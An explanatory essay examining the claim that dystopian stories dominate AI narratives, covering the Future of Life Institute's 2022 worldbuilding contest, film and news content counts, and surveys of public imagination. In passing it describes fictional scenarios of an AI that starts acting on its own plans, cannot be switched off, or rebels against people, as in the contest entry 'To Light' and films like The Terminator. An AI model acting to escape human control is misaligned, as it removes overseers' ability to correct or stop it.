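# The claim that dystopian stories dominate AI narratives and crowd out positive visions

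## What is the claim, and why did the Future of Life Institute run a contest about it?

An AI narrative is any story, fictional or factual, about machines credited with intelligence. The term covers films like *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as well as a newspaper report on a chatbot. Since the late 2010s, some researchers, writers and charities have argued that most AI narratives are dystopian, meaning set in a future much worse than the present, and that as a result the public has trouble picturing a good future with AI. Many of them want someone to fund more hopeful stories.

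The argument has four steps:

1. Most stories about AI are dystopian (the dominance claim).
2. Dystopian stories leave people less able to imagine good futures with AI (the crowding-out claim).
3. A society needs pictures of a good future in order to steer towards one.
4. So somebody should commission hopeful stories.

People tend to state all four claims together, but each can be true or false separately. Films could be as gloomy as alleged without harming anyone's imagination, since people also form ideas about AI from adverts, from work and from using it. The public could lack hopeful pictures of AI for reasons unrelated to films. A country might manage a new technology well enough by preventing known harms one at a time, with no shared idea of where it was going. And someone who accepts the first three claims can still doubt the fourth, because a story written for a prize may be dull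 or go unread.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, acted on the argument in January 2022 by launching a worldbuilding contest. Worldbuilding is the craft of inventing a detailed and consistent fictional world with its own history, institutions and technology. FLI states its premise near the top of the contest page, *Worldbuilding competition*: "Depictions of the future in the media are overwhelmingly dystopian."

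That sentence is about the future in general. A film about a drowned city or a plague would support it without involving AI, and a cheerful film about a household robot in the present day would not count against it. The claim that dystopian stories dominate AI narratives is narrower and needs its own evidence. The contest page doesn't count films or articles to support either claim. A 2018 report by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, often mentioned alongside FLI's argument, covers exaggerated hopes as well as exaggerated fears.

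### FLI's reasons

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out four goals when they announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned with AI risk write. FLI hoped to get people thinking about the future in more positive terms, find ideas for its policy work and grants, change its messaging, and meet collaborators from outside its usual circle, especially artists and writers. The hope for policy ideas had some precedent, since several FLI initiatives had come out of a worldbuilding event in 2019.

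Vivid pictures of a disaster, like those in films, make it easy to imagine. People then react to the possibility of the disaster, ignore its probability, and may come to oppose the technology outright. Risk communicators often try to soften a warning by pairing it with a solution. FLI's staff thought this inadequate, because telling people how much can be done to reduce a danger gives them no reason to accept any danger at all. To accept some, people would have to see what they stood to gain. FLI had trouble describing the gain from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as people at essentially every intellectual task, because so few people had worked out what a good future with AGI might contain.

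This complaint is separate from the crowding-out claim, although FLI made both in the same post. The harm here is exaggerated fear, which a person could feel while still having a clear idea of a good future. The complaint also applies to the organisation's own output as much as Hollywood's, since warning people is a large part of FLI's work.

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive vice-president, argued for positive visions by comparing societies to parents on a podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Parents protect their children by thinking of everything that could go wrong, he said, but a parent who imagined nothing else would not be a great parent, because they would miss opportunities and never weigh risks against benefits. Aguirre thought the same was true of societies, which have drifted into going wherever technology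 and markets take them and can't know what to do now without a goal. He expected people with a goal to get closer to it than people without one, though he did not expect the real 2045 to match anybody's plan.

Aguirre said that a lot of effort had gone into imagining dystopias, and added, "I think this is good." So the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was asking for balance, not an end to fiction that warns people about bad outcomes. Two years later, it ran *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), a contest for creative work on the risks of AI far beyond human ability, with $70,000 for its six main winners.

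The comparison with parents supports the third step of the argument but gives little support to the second, because it doesn't suggest that worrying about lions makes a parent worse at planning a birthday. Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, came closer to the crowding-out claim when she spoke to *IEEE Spectrum* for *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022). She said she felt bombarded by images of dystopia, which made her wonder what effect they had on society's worldview, but she didn't offer an answer.

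Yelizarova also thought hopeful futures were scarce because they are harder to invent. A writer has to solve real problems to imagine one, such as how governments avoid an arms race over AGI or how to build an AGI that shares human goals. A writer who wants a catastrophe can leave those problems unsolved. If she is right, detailed hopeful futures would be scarce even without films like *The Terminator*, so their scarcity would not by itself be evidence of crowding out.

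### The rules and the entries

Every entry had to fit a set of ground rules:

- It is 2045, and AGI arrived no later than 2040.
- Technology is moving fast, with AI changing one part of the economy after another.
- No single power dominates: the US, the EU and China hold one another in a nervous but stable balance, and India, Africa and South America are gaining on them.
- The world still has its troubles, but it has escaped large wars and disasters on a global scale.
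- Life in 2045 is no dystopia, and the prospects are good.

The contest therefore fixed the happy outcome in advance, and entrants had to explain how the world got there. Several early commenters thought the combination of assumptions implausible. FLI's staff replied in a note added to the announcement that they had chosen the assumptions to make people work out how to avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets of power as AGI arrives.

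An entry had four parts: a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one data point (such as a change in GDP) for each year; two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following someone through a day in 2045; answers to 14 questions; and a piece of art, music or video. Entrants had to say how AGI had stayed under control, whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest, and how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% now lived. They also had to say which human rights Americans enjoyed *less* securely than in 2022, so FLI evidently expected a good future to include losses. That fits Yelizarova's remark to *IEEE Spectrum* that "we're not trying to push utopia".

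First prize was $20,000. The two entries in second place would get $10,000 each, the next five $2,000 each and another ten $1,000 each, and the judges could add up to five awards of up to $2,000. These add up to at most $70,000, but FLI paid teams more than individuals, with double the prize for a team of five, and *IEEE Spectrum* reported a total of up to $140,000. The contest drew 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries, and FLI picked 20 finalists.

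The finalists' worlds had little in common beyond the ground rules. Jackson Wagner, a finalist who wrote a guide to the others, imagined governments using prediction markets to make wiser decisions. A team from Kenya imagined "digital nations" that people could join from anywhere. In another world, most people could no longer tell whether a stranger online was human or AI, and did not much care.

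### A winning world

The first prize went to "To Light", by Mako Yass of Auckland, a programmer by background who had also studied analytic philosophy. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* podcast, Yass said he had entered mainly because other people were arguing that nobody could satisfy the rules. He thought they had a good point, but he saw flaws in their argument.

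"To Light" assumes that if developers keep training more powerful systems, one of them will suddenly start making and acting on its own plans, and nobody will be able to turn it off. People usually get new things wrong the first time, and here they would have only one try. Yass's solution is a test that reveals what an AI system intends and expects before anyone releases it. In his story, researchers report that a new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. The shock leads to a worldwide alliance, whose best thinkers work together in secure virtual spaces until they have built a safe AGI.

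After that, an AI designs Brightmoss, a living medicine that stays in the body, cures most diseases and greatly lengthens life. Drones shaped like doves hand it out free. Each person receives an equal share of humanity's future resources, along with financial advice good enough to keep the shares from ending up with a few people (Yass was unsure whether this would suffice without further redistribution). A process called "tempering" moves a human mind into a stronger and more flexible form. Some people move to vast structures around the sun. Others reject all of this. They live in simpler communities, have their own sinister name for Brightmoss, and grow old and die. Nobody forces the drug on them, but Yass regards each of these deaths as a tragedy, and the main problem left in his world is how to persuade them to accept it.

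So the prize-winning "positive vision" centres on a prediction of human extinction, and its good future comes about because people took that prediction seriously. Yass had thought through the safety test and the politics around it, but he told his interviewer that he had "no concrete ideas" about tempering, because he did not think anyone could know at this point. FLI had asked for a plausible route to 2045, and most of the thinking went into that route.

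Two entries shared second place. One was "Crossing Points", which the Future of Life Institute presented on its podcast as a world where people design AI inclusively. The other came from seven researchers at two Cambridge institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre, which co-wrote the 2018 report. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) calls the Cambridge world "Meraki", while the podcast calls it "Core Central". In it, a supercomputer under Antarctica oversees a network of regional AI systems that handle much of the world's administration. Ordinary people rarely deal with these systems directly and instead meet friendly "Avatars", who work as teachers and doctors. A new United Nations agency checks that the network takes account of values from many cultures. The team did not think this arrangement was inherently safe. John Burden, one of the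 seven, told the podcast that such centralisation could end in totalitarianism if people handled it badly.

### Where the argument came from and who makes it now

The third step is much older than the worry about AI. Its classic statement is *The Image of the Future*, by the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak, published in Dutch in 1955 and in English in 1961. Polak surveyed Western history from antiquity onwards and argued that a culture flourishes while its image of the future is vigorous and hopeful, and decays once that image fades. He feared that post-war Europe had run out of such images. His evidence leaves the direction of cause unclear, since a society that is doing well has good reason to be hopeful.

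The American science-fiction writer Neal Stephenson made this complaint about his own genre in 2011. In his essay "Innovation Starvation", he wrote that the United States had lost the ability to carry out big projects like the space programme, and that science fiction had gone from optimism about technology to a darker view. He thought writers could help by giving engineers a detailed picture of an invention to aim at. This idea led to Project Hieroglyph, based at Arizona State University, and its 2014 anthology. FactorDaily's *Can science fiction really, realistically help build better futures?* later cited a second anthology alongside it as another attempt to "inspire innovation" through fiction. Stephenson was thinking mostly of large-scale engineering, while FLI's contest applied much the same idea to AI, and to institutions and treaties as well as machines.

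In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had no settled plan for getting the winning worlds in front of a large audience, which matters if the aim is to change how the public thinks. Its staff talked of working with screenwriters, and *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) soon reported that FLI had joined the Writers Guild of America East and the group Hollywood, Health and Society in the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest. The contest was for the pilot episode of a television series set in a future most people would like to live in. The podcast came next, with an episode for each of the eight top worlds. FLI endorsed none of them and invited listeners to ask what they would prefer.

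Other organisations have since taken up the cause, including the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technology. Its Existential Hope programme circulates "more constructive visions of the future". The programme's director, Beatrice Erkers, interviewed two novelists for *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), partly to find out why people's imaginations "keep sliding toward empire and catastrophe".

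In the same year Metagov, a group that studies how online communities govern themselves, started the Protopian Prize for short stories. Kevin Kelly, one of the judges, coined "protopian" for a future that improves in small, continuous steps but never becomes perfect. That definition would probably rule out "To Light". According to Metagov's *Seminar* (2026), one of the two categories is for stories about "public AI", and the organisers wanted to hear which laws and institutions would make AI add to what people can do instead of taking their jobs. FLI had first asked entrants how humanity was still alive. In *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*, a call for entries, Schroeder (2026), another judge, gave the prize as $5,000 in each category and pictured officials who are sick of dystopia and know that utopia is unworkable. Entries closed on 31 July 2026, and Metagov has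 since arranged an online reading for the first winners.

The largest sums so far have come from XPRIZE, a foundation that runs competitions for inventors. Its Future Vision prize was for trailers of optimistic science-fiction films, whether or not they dealt with AI, and it drew more than 2,500 entries, according to *Future Vision XPRIZE* (Kelley, 2026). A trailer takes less work than FLI's four-part entry, and the reward was far bigger. In September 2026, *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026) reported that the winning trailer, which was made with AI, received a $2.5 million investment towards a feature film.

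## Are stories about AI mostly dystopian?

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a longer study of how people portray AI, had been out for three years when FLI called depictions of the future "overwhelmingly dystopian" in 2022. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, produced it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Centre's *AI Narratives* page lists seven authors, including Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. The study drew on four workshops in Cambridge and London in 2017 and 2018, where more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers, discussed stories about AI from the English-speaking West.

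One worry that prompted the project was "a prevalence of narratives of fear", which is close to FLI's complaint. But the Royal Society team concluded that popular portrayals run to extremes in both directions, not that most stories are dystopian. As an example of the hopeful extreme, they quoted a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists suggested that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty.

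They thought both extremes did harm. Inflated hopes can produce a bubble, and when it bursts the public may lose confidence in the technology and the people promoting it. Inflated fears can lead governments to over-regulate, or to focus on humanoid robots while neglecting biased software already in use. FLI's contest page mentions only the harm from inflated fears.

The report also discusses at length who tells the stories, which FLI's argument hardly touches. Women and people of colour have less access to training, money and large audiences, so fewer of the well-known stories about AI are theirs. Stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with European features. On this view, an optimistic film made by the same groups of people about the same kind of robot would leave much of the problem in place. The team wrote that trying to control public narratives is "neither achievable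 nor desirable". They recommended being open about uncertainty, bringing in a wider range of authors, and getting researchers and the public to talk to each other.

The press announcement, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), was blunter, saying that Western stories "predominantly show hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator". Anyone who read only the announcement would get an impression much closer to the dominance claim. The workshops hadn't produced a count to support that statement, and the report lists a study of ten years of media coverage among the research still needed.

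### Why dystopias are easier to sell

The Royal Society team's explanation for why gloomy stories get made and noticed starts with the need for conflict. In a perfect world nothing goes wrong, so a writer has little to tell. Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, made the same point. The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024) quotes him as saying, "If you imagine a future that's wonderful, you don't have a story." This obstacle is separate from the real-world problems that Yelizarova thought a hopeful writer must solve, because a writer could solve all of them and still have no plot.

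Stories need conflict, which makes positive visions of AI harder to write, but the conflict doesn't have to come from the machines. Iain M. Banks set his Culture novels in a rich and free society run by benevolent AIs called Minds, and most of the conflict comes from that society's dealings with other civilisations.

Films also cost so much that studios prefer to repeat what has already worked. Lana Wachowski, co-director of *The Matrix*, complained that studios approve films based on past films, because nobody can model originality economically. The *Terminator* series began in 1984, and its sixth film was on the way when the report came out. The same habit could help hopeful stories, since a single hit would give studios something new to copy.

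Newspaper journalists who are short of time and advertising income use pictures that readers already know, and in the UK the picture for an article on AI safety is very often the Terminator. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when FLI first talked about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it.

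Conflict and commercial caution also shape stories outside the West, yet Japan's best-known robots are much friendlier. The Royal Society team contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a blue robot cat, and mentioned Astro Boy, the kindly hero of a manga series that began in 1952. Japanese writers more often present AI as a friend or a tool than as a slave or servant. If that is right, writers can resist the pressures towards dystopia. But this comparison relies on famous characters. Japan also produced the much darker *Ghost in the Shell*, and the team left a proper comparison between countries to a later project.

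### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal went on to sort the material more systematically. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and arranged what they found into four pairs:

- **Immortality and inhumanity.** People hope that AI will let them live much longer, and fear that they will lose their identity in the process.
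- **Ease and obsolescence.** They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming redundant.
- **Gratification and alienation.** They hope that AI will satisfy their desires, and fear that humans will then have no need of one another.
- **Dominance and uprising.** They hope that AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn on them.

Control connects the two halves of each pair. An army of obedient robots fulfils the hope for dominance, but it becomes an uprising once it stops obeying.

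This is a classification and not a count. It has as many hopes as fears because Cave and Dihal put each hope with a parallel fear, and the scheme would look the same if 290 of the 300 works were bleak. It does show that the tradition contains detailed and very old hopes as well as fears. The earliest intelligent machines in literature, in Homer's *Iliad*, are golden attendants who faithfully help the lame god Hephaestus. (The eight categories later became the basis for a survey of the British public.)

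Academics who work on AI have described much the same split. In the summer of 2020, 25 scholars from fields as different as engineering and literature were interviewed about the AI stories they thought most common. They said public conversation swings between AI as a threat and AI as the answer to every problem. One said Hollywood's two main plots were the machine that wants to be human and the machine that rebels. The scholars saw a lack of stories about everyday life with AI and what ordinary people might want from it, which they thought attracted less attention and so less advertising money. These impressions are informed, but they come from people whose job is partly to correct popular ideas about AI, and they don't show how many stories of each kind exist.

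### Counts of films

Journalists still assume that AI stories are mostly dystopian. Chow (2026) reported in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* that "a slew of movies about tech villains" could harm the industry's AI ambitions. But a tech villain may just be a ruthless executive, and a film about one need not be set in the future. Testing whether dystopian stories dominate requires deciding which films are about AI and then sorting them by a fixed rule.

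The largest attempt to measure this is *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from Stat Significant, a newsletter that applies statistics to popular culture. It used a model trained to find AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify them as friend or foe. Nearly 15% of mainstream films from this decade have an AI character. The AI is a villain about half the time, and that share has stayed the same for seventy years. AI villains have become more common only because AI characters have. The method has trouble with films that have both heroic and villainous AIs, such as *Terminator 2*.

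Half is well short of "overwhelmingly", and a study with a stricter choice of films found a slightly lower share. Nadine Hammele's 2024 book covers feature films made in Europe, North America and Australia from the 1970s to the 2010s, and uses a narrow definition of AI that excludes cyborgs and robotic beings from alien planets. Kurpicz-Briki reports Hammele's figures in *Threat, liberation and relationship*. In 29 films an AI threatens people, and in 15 of those it threatens the whole of society. In 21, the AI is good and needs rescuing from humans who want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy it. Another 20 are about relationships. If no film appears twice, the total is 70, with a threatening AI in 41% and a threat to all of society in 21%.

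The other 41 films are not necessarily cheerful. Hammele found that the romances between humans and AIs all eventually fail, as do the parent-child relationships. Only the friendships tend to turn out well, usually after the human first rejects the AI and the two then go on a mission together. Stories about persecuted machines and failed romances give viewers little sense of a future worth working for.

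Jason Boyd, who writes for a fan site, asked whether the AI wins. In Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, the table covers 157 films:

| How the film ends | Films | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People stop a dangerous AI | 81 | 52% |
| AI causes no catastrophe that ends humanity | 56 | 36% |
| AI wins for good | 20 | 13% |

In these figures, AI catastrophe is the exception, but the first two rows need care. AI is a serious danger in 101 of the 157 films (64%), a higher share than in either of the other counts. Boyd counts the original *Terminator* as a film in which people avert the threat ("sort of"), even though its machines devastate the world a few years later. A rule that keeps this film out of the worst category will make cinema look more optimistic than most viewers would say it is. Boyd's article also gives its sample size as 61 films in one place and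 157 in another.

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used software to analyze film synopses instead of judging each film by hand. The study searched the film database IMDb for films about robots and AI, and collected synopses of 113 of them, 565 pages in all. The software then sorted passages with similar words into six groups. The largest group, labelled "antagonist", had 27% of the passages the software could classify, and the next largest, labelled "support", had 22%.

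These figures are shares of text, not of films, so a long synopsis counts for more than a short one, and a series with many sequels counts for a great deal. The "support" group consists largely of *Star Wars*, and its typical words include "ship", "rebel", "falcon" and "reactor". The "antagonist" group draws heavily on the *Terminator* films, and its typical words refer to doors, trucks and guns. Neither list has much to do with intelligent machines. The software separated space battles from gunfights, and Peiro and colleagues then interpreted the first as AI helping humanity and the second as AI attacking it. The near-tie between the two groups is therefore weak evidence about how often films are dystopian.

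None of these counts tests FLI's own claim, which was about the future in general. The closest is an analysis by The Pudding, a site that publishes visual essays. The Pudding took the 200 science-fiction films and television shows from each decade since the 1950s with the most votes from IMDb users, had the language model GPT-4o answer questions about each one, and checked samples by hand. A typical 1950s story was set in the viewer's own world, which an outside threat then disrupted. Recent stories are more likely to begin in a world already worse than ours, with poverty, great suffering or an authoritarian government.

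So FLI was right about the direction of change, at least for the settings of popular science fiction. But the newer stories still usually end with the heroes having made their world better. The essay's author finds these films pessimistic anyway, because if the plot is a forecast, things have to get terrible before anyone fixes them.

### How one film can count both ways

Pixar's 2008 film *WALL-E* shows how much the answer depends on the rule for classifying a story as dystopian. People have buried the Earth in rubbish and left. Centuries later, their descendants live on a luxury spaceship, so used to floating chairs that they can barely walk. The ship's autopilot has secret orders never to take them home. A small rubbish-collecting robot falls in love with another robot, they help the captain switch off the autopilot, and everyone returns to Earth to start again.

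Stat Significant uses *WALL-E* as an example of a sympathetic AI, and Boyd says the film isn't an AI apocalypse. But its setting is dystopian, and its autopilot would put it in any count of films with a hostile AI. It also has a hopeful ending. Each of these classifications is reasonable, so a researcher who looked only at the setting could get the opposite result from one who looked only at the hero, even if they studied the same films.

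*Her* (2013) is hard to classify for another reason. A lonely man falls in love with an AI, which eventually outgrows him and leaves. Nobody dies, and the city around him is clean and prosperous. Boyd files it under "No Doom" but adds that it is not reassuring. It counts as a non-dystopian film when testing whether dystopias dominate, but it offers very little to someone who wants pictures of a good future with AI. The same problem affects all the counts above, since a film can avoid being a dystopia without showing anything to aim for.

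Andrew Maynard, who studies the social effects of new technology at Arizona State University, could not find a good database of films in which AI helps to bring about a dystopian or utopian future, so he built one. He released it in May 2026 in *AI movies and dystopian/utopian futures* (2020science, 2026). It covers 169 feature films from 1927 to 2026, from many countries, all with AI as a main driver of the plot, and sorts their futures into eight categories. The kind of future a film shows is more relevant to the claim that dystopian stories dominate than whether its AI is friendly. Maynard also published the data, so others can sort the films into different categories.

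All these tallies of films also share the weakness of giving a forgotten film the same weight as *The Matrix*, even though the public does not. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of a list of AI films that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. A few famous dystopias could therefore dominate people's idea of AI even if they are a minority of the films.

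Scholars may have added to the effect. In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) examined nine films with at least 200,000 IMDb votes each and observed that the dark live-action classics have had sustained scholarly attention. Other films in the sample show people and AI living together, often with the AI in a caring role. Nine films are too few to estimate what share of AI films are dystopian, but they show that large audiences have watched both kinds. *Star Wars* is at least as famous as *The Terminator*, and most people are fond of its robots.

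### News

The claim that dystopian stories dominate also covers factual stories, where the older evidence goes against it. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied *New York Times* coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016 and had paid annotators rate paragraphs that mentioned it. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years. Kelley and colleagues cite a second analysis of news sentiment, which also did not support the idea that coverage of AI is negative.

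Both studies predate the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so they don't cover recent reporting, and one American newspaper doesn't represent the world's press well. They also measured only words, not images. If an encouraging article about medical scans ran with a picture of the Terminator's red-eyed metal skull, a study of the text would count the article as positive, but a reader who glanced at the picture and skipped the article would have seen only the dystopian image.

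## Do dystopian stories stop people imagining good futures with AI?

The crowding-out claim is about what people can imagine, which is separate from what they expect and how they feel. Someone could describe a war against robots in detail, think it will never happen, and feel cheerful about AI. Research on science fiction and AI has mostly measured feelings, for example by asking whether people support the technology. Such questions don't identify people who are relaxed about AI but can't picture a good future with it.

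### Sixty interviews in Budapest

The most direct evidence comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which draws on interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or worked in IT. Thirty were interviewed between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine both a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. They asked separately what the student actually expected.

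The students came up with bad futures easily. One began with a world where "everything is in flames, and you're running away", then described a civil war between humans and robots, a robot dictatorship, and people living in smaller civilisations. He thought it came from a film but couldn't remember which. For many students, the first image was from *The Terminator*. About a third gave a title or similar reference instead of a description, such as "Like the Matrix!", and relied on the interviewer to know the rest.

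Most of the students' descriptions of good futures were short and general. "Healthcare and education would be much better," said one student, who added that every country would be safer. Ease was by far the most common theme, with students imagining robots that cooked and washed the dishes, or a house that obeyed spoken commands. Some students did describe a good future in detail, using their own ideas, news about AI, conversations with friends and family, or games. Very few used films, and the only titles mentioned were *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*, in which the rich live in comfort on a space station while everyone else struggles on a ruined Earth. Students also took hopeful material from dark films, borrowing pleasant early scenes from before things go wrong.

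Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. One said this was because films show bad futures more often, since bad futures have "more potential for drama". Fewer students said the good future was easier. Some of them may have been describing their hopes, like the student who found it easier partly because he wanted it to happen.

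The bad futures were also larger in scale than the good ones. They were set a century or two away and involved conscious machines and collapsing civilisations, while the good futures usually resembled the present day with better appliances. Most students could extend a current trend, but they rarely imagined people living or governing themselves differently, which is what FLI had asked its entrants to do.

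Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked. Only eight said it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those had referred to it anyway. But only two students thought it highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest thought that films exaggerated real problems. They considered helpful household robots much more achievable than a robot uprising, so their expectations were closer to their vague good futures than to their vivid bad ones. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to the gloom in films. Vicsek and Pinter see a danger in this scepticism, because people may dismiss a real risk if it sounds like the plot of a film.

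By the second round, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. Some thought the new systems made science fiction look more plausible, and others thought they showed how exaggerated it was. Using AI also gave students new material for good futures, but these tended to resemble the present, and many students still found them hard to imagine. This counts slightly against the idea that films cause the gap, since the difficulty remained after students came to rely less on films. But the films they saw as children may still influence them, even after a few years of using chatbots.

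### Other explanations for the gap

Vicsek and Pinter's definition of the imagination gap includes a cause, the spread of dystopian stories, especially science fiction. Their interviews are much better evidence that the gap exists than that these stories cause it, because every student had grown up in a culture full of them and there was no unexposed group for comparison. Such a group would be hard to find, since even the 45 of 60 students who did not like science fiction had picked up its plots from jokes, the internet and other people. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

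Bad futures may be easier to describe. A disaster can fit into one scene, but a good future consists of many people living well in different ways, and they may disagree about what living well means. Yelizarova thought this kind of difficulty held back professional writers, and it would hold back students too. Asking students the same questions about a subject with few famous films, such as farming, would help test this. If they described famine vividly and thriving farms vaguely, films about AI could not fully explain the gap.

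The size of the gap is also unclear. Vicsek and Pinter compared how much students said about each future and how vividly they said it, but they don't report word counts or ratings. And a student who answers "Like the Matrix!" has given less detail than one who lists the chores a robot might do, and may not have imagined any of the detail in the film.

Even if stories are responsible, they could produce the gap in two ways. Dystopian stories might crowd hopeful ideas out of people's minds, or people might just have come across too few hopeful stories. Vicsek and Pinter's conclusion is closer to the second explanation, since they say the students lacked hopeful stories to build on. Either explanation would be a reason to commission hopeful stories. But if the problem is a shortage, films like *The Terminator* don't harm people's imagination, and making fewer of them would not help.

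Vicsek and Pinter suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They mention FLI's contest, which was similar, as one of the emerging efforts to supply what their students lacked. They add that the results have to reach people outside expert workshops to make much difference to public debate.

### Hopes the public had already heard

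If dystopian stories had crowded out hopeful ideas about AI, few people would have heard those ideas. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The survey describes opinion well before ChatGPT. Respondents who had never heard of AI, or weren't sure whether they had, skipped most of the questions.

Cave and Dihal had found four hopes and four fears in stories, and Cave and colleagues turned these into eight short statements. People said which ones they had come across in the media or in conversation. They then rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated how likely it was on a similar scale. In the table, "excited" and "likely" mean a score of 8 or more, and "concerned" means 3 or less.

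| What AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Fear: replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Hope: let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Fear: make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Hope: become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Fear: make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
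| Hope: strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Fear: let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Three of the hopes were about as well known as the fears paired with them. In the last pair, the fear that computers might become more powerful than us was better known than the hope of smarter weapons. The hopes had therefore reached the public, but this doesn't refute the crowding-out claim, because recognising a sentence takes far less imagination than describing a future. It does suggest that people lacked detail about these hopes. The best-known hope, an easier life, is also the one the Budapest students fell back on.

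People's feelings about the hopes are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to commission hopeful stories. Only two of the eight statements, those about an easier life and living forever, excited more people than they worried. The statement about a perfect friend worried almost three times as many people as it excited, although Cave and colleagues had thought it sounded wholly positive. They suggest people saw the fear paired with this hope. Even a cheerful short story about a perfect artificial friend could get the same reaction.

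The survey can't show how much of this worry came from fiction. The statement about computers becoming "more powerful than us" doesn't mention a rebellion, so the 44% who had heard it may have been thinking of chess programs or of an uprising like the one in *The Terminator*. The statement about replacing people also didn't separate work from friendship, an oversight Cave and colleagues admit.

They found another reason why people might not work towards a good future. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said nobody would ask them, while others said companies would go ahead regardless or nothing could stop the technology. People with a detailed picture of a good future would have the same reasons for not working towards it.

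### Films and attitudes

If science fiction made people hostile to AI, its keenest viewers should be among the most hostile. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and surveyed 1,205 of them again that autumn. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, based on whether people backed its development and public funding for research, and whether they opposed a ban.

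Watching science fiction had no reliable overall link with support for AI in March, or with how support changed by the autumn. But people who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 points more favourable than those who seldom did, after allowing for politics, education and other differences.

Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among regular followers of technology news, keen viewers had a predicted score of 2.89 in the autumn, against 2.30 for people who didn't watch the genre. But among keen viewers, those who often talked about technology scored 1.77, and those who never did scored 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that encouraging news made the friendly machines in films more believable, while menacing machines came up more in conversation because they are more dramatic. These effects were small, explaining less than one percentage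 point of the variation in people's views. The viewing question also covered all science fiction, so if *Star Wars* makes people like AI and *The Terminator* makes them dislike it, the two effects could cancel out.

Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer such as robots or computers. Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, the AI that starts the film's war. In the UK, Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and 14 out of 622 mentioned fiction. The Budapest students mentioned fiction far more often, but they had up to an hour to talk, and much of the conversation was about the distant future. People may use films mainly to think about the distant future, and think of something more ordinary when asked what AI is.

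Audiences also seem able to tell fiction from prediction. For *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). The groups named more than 40 books and films, but when people argued that a fictional danger could come true, they supported the point with real events, such as the thalidomide scandal or the nuclear bomb. Only one group clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research, and they thought a human clone would be the same age as the original and blink at the same time.

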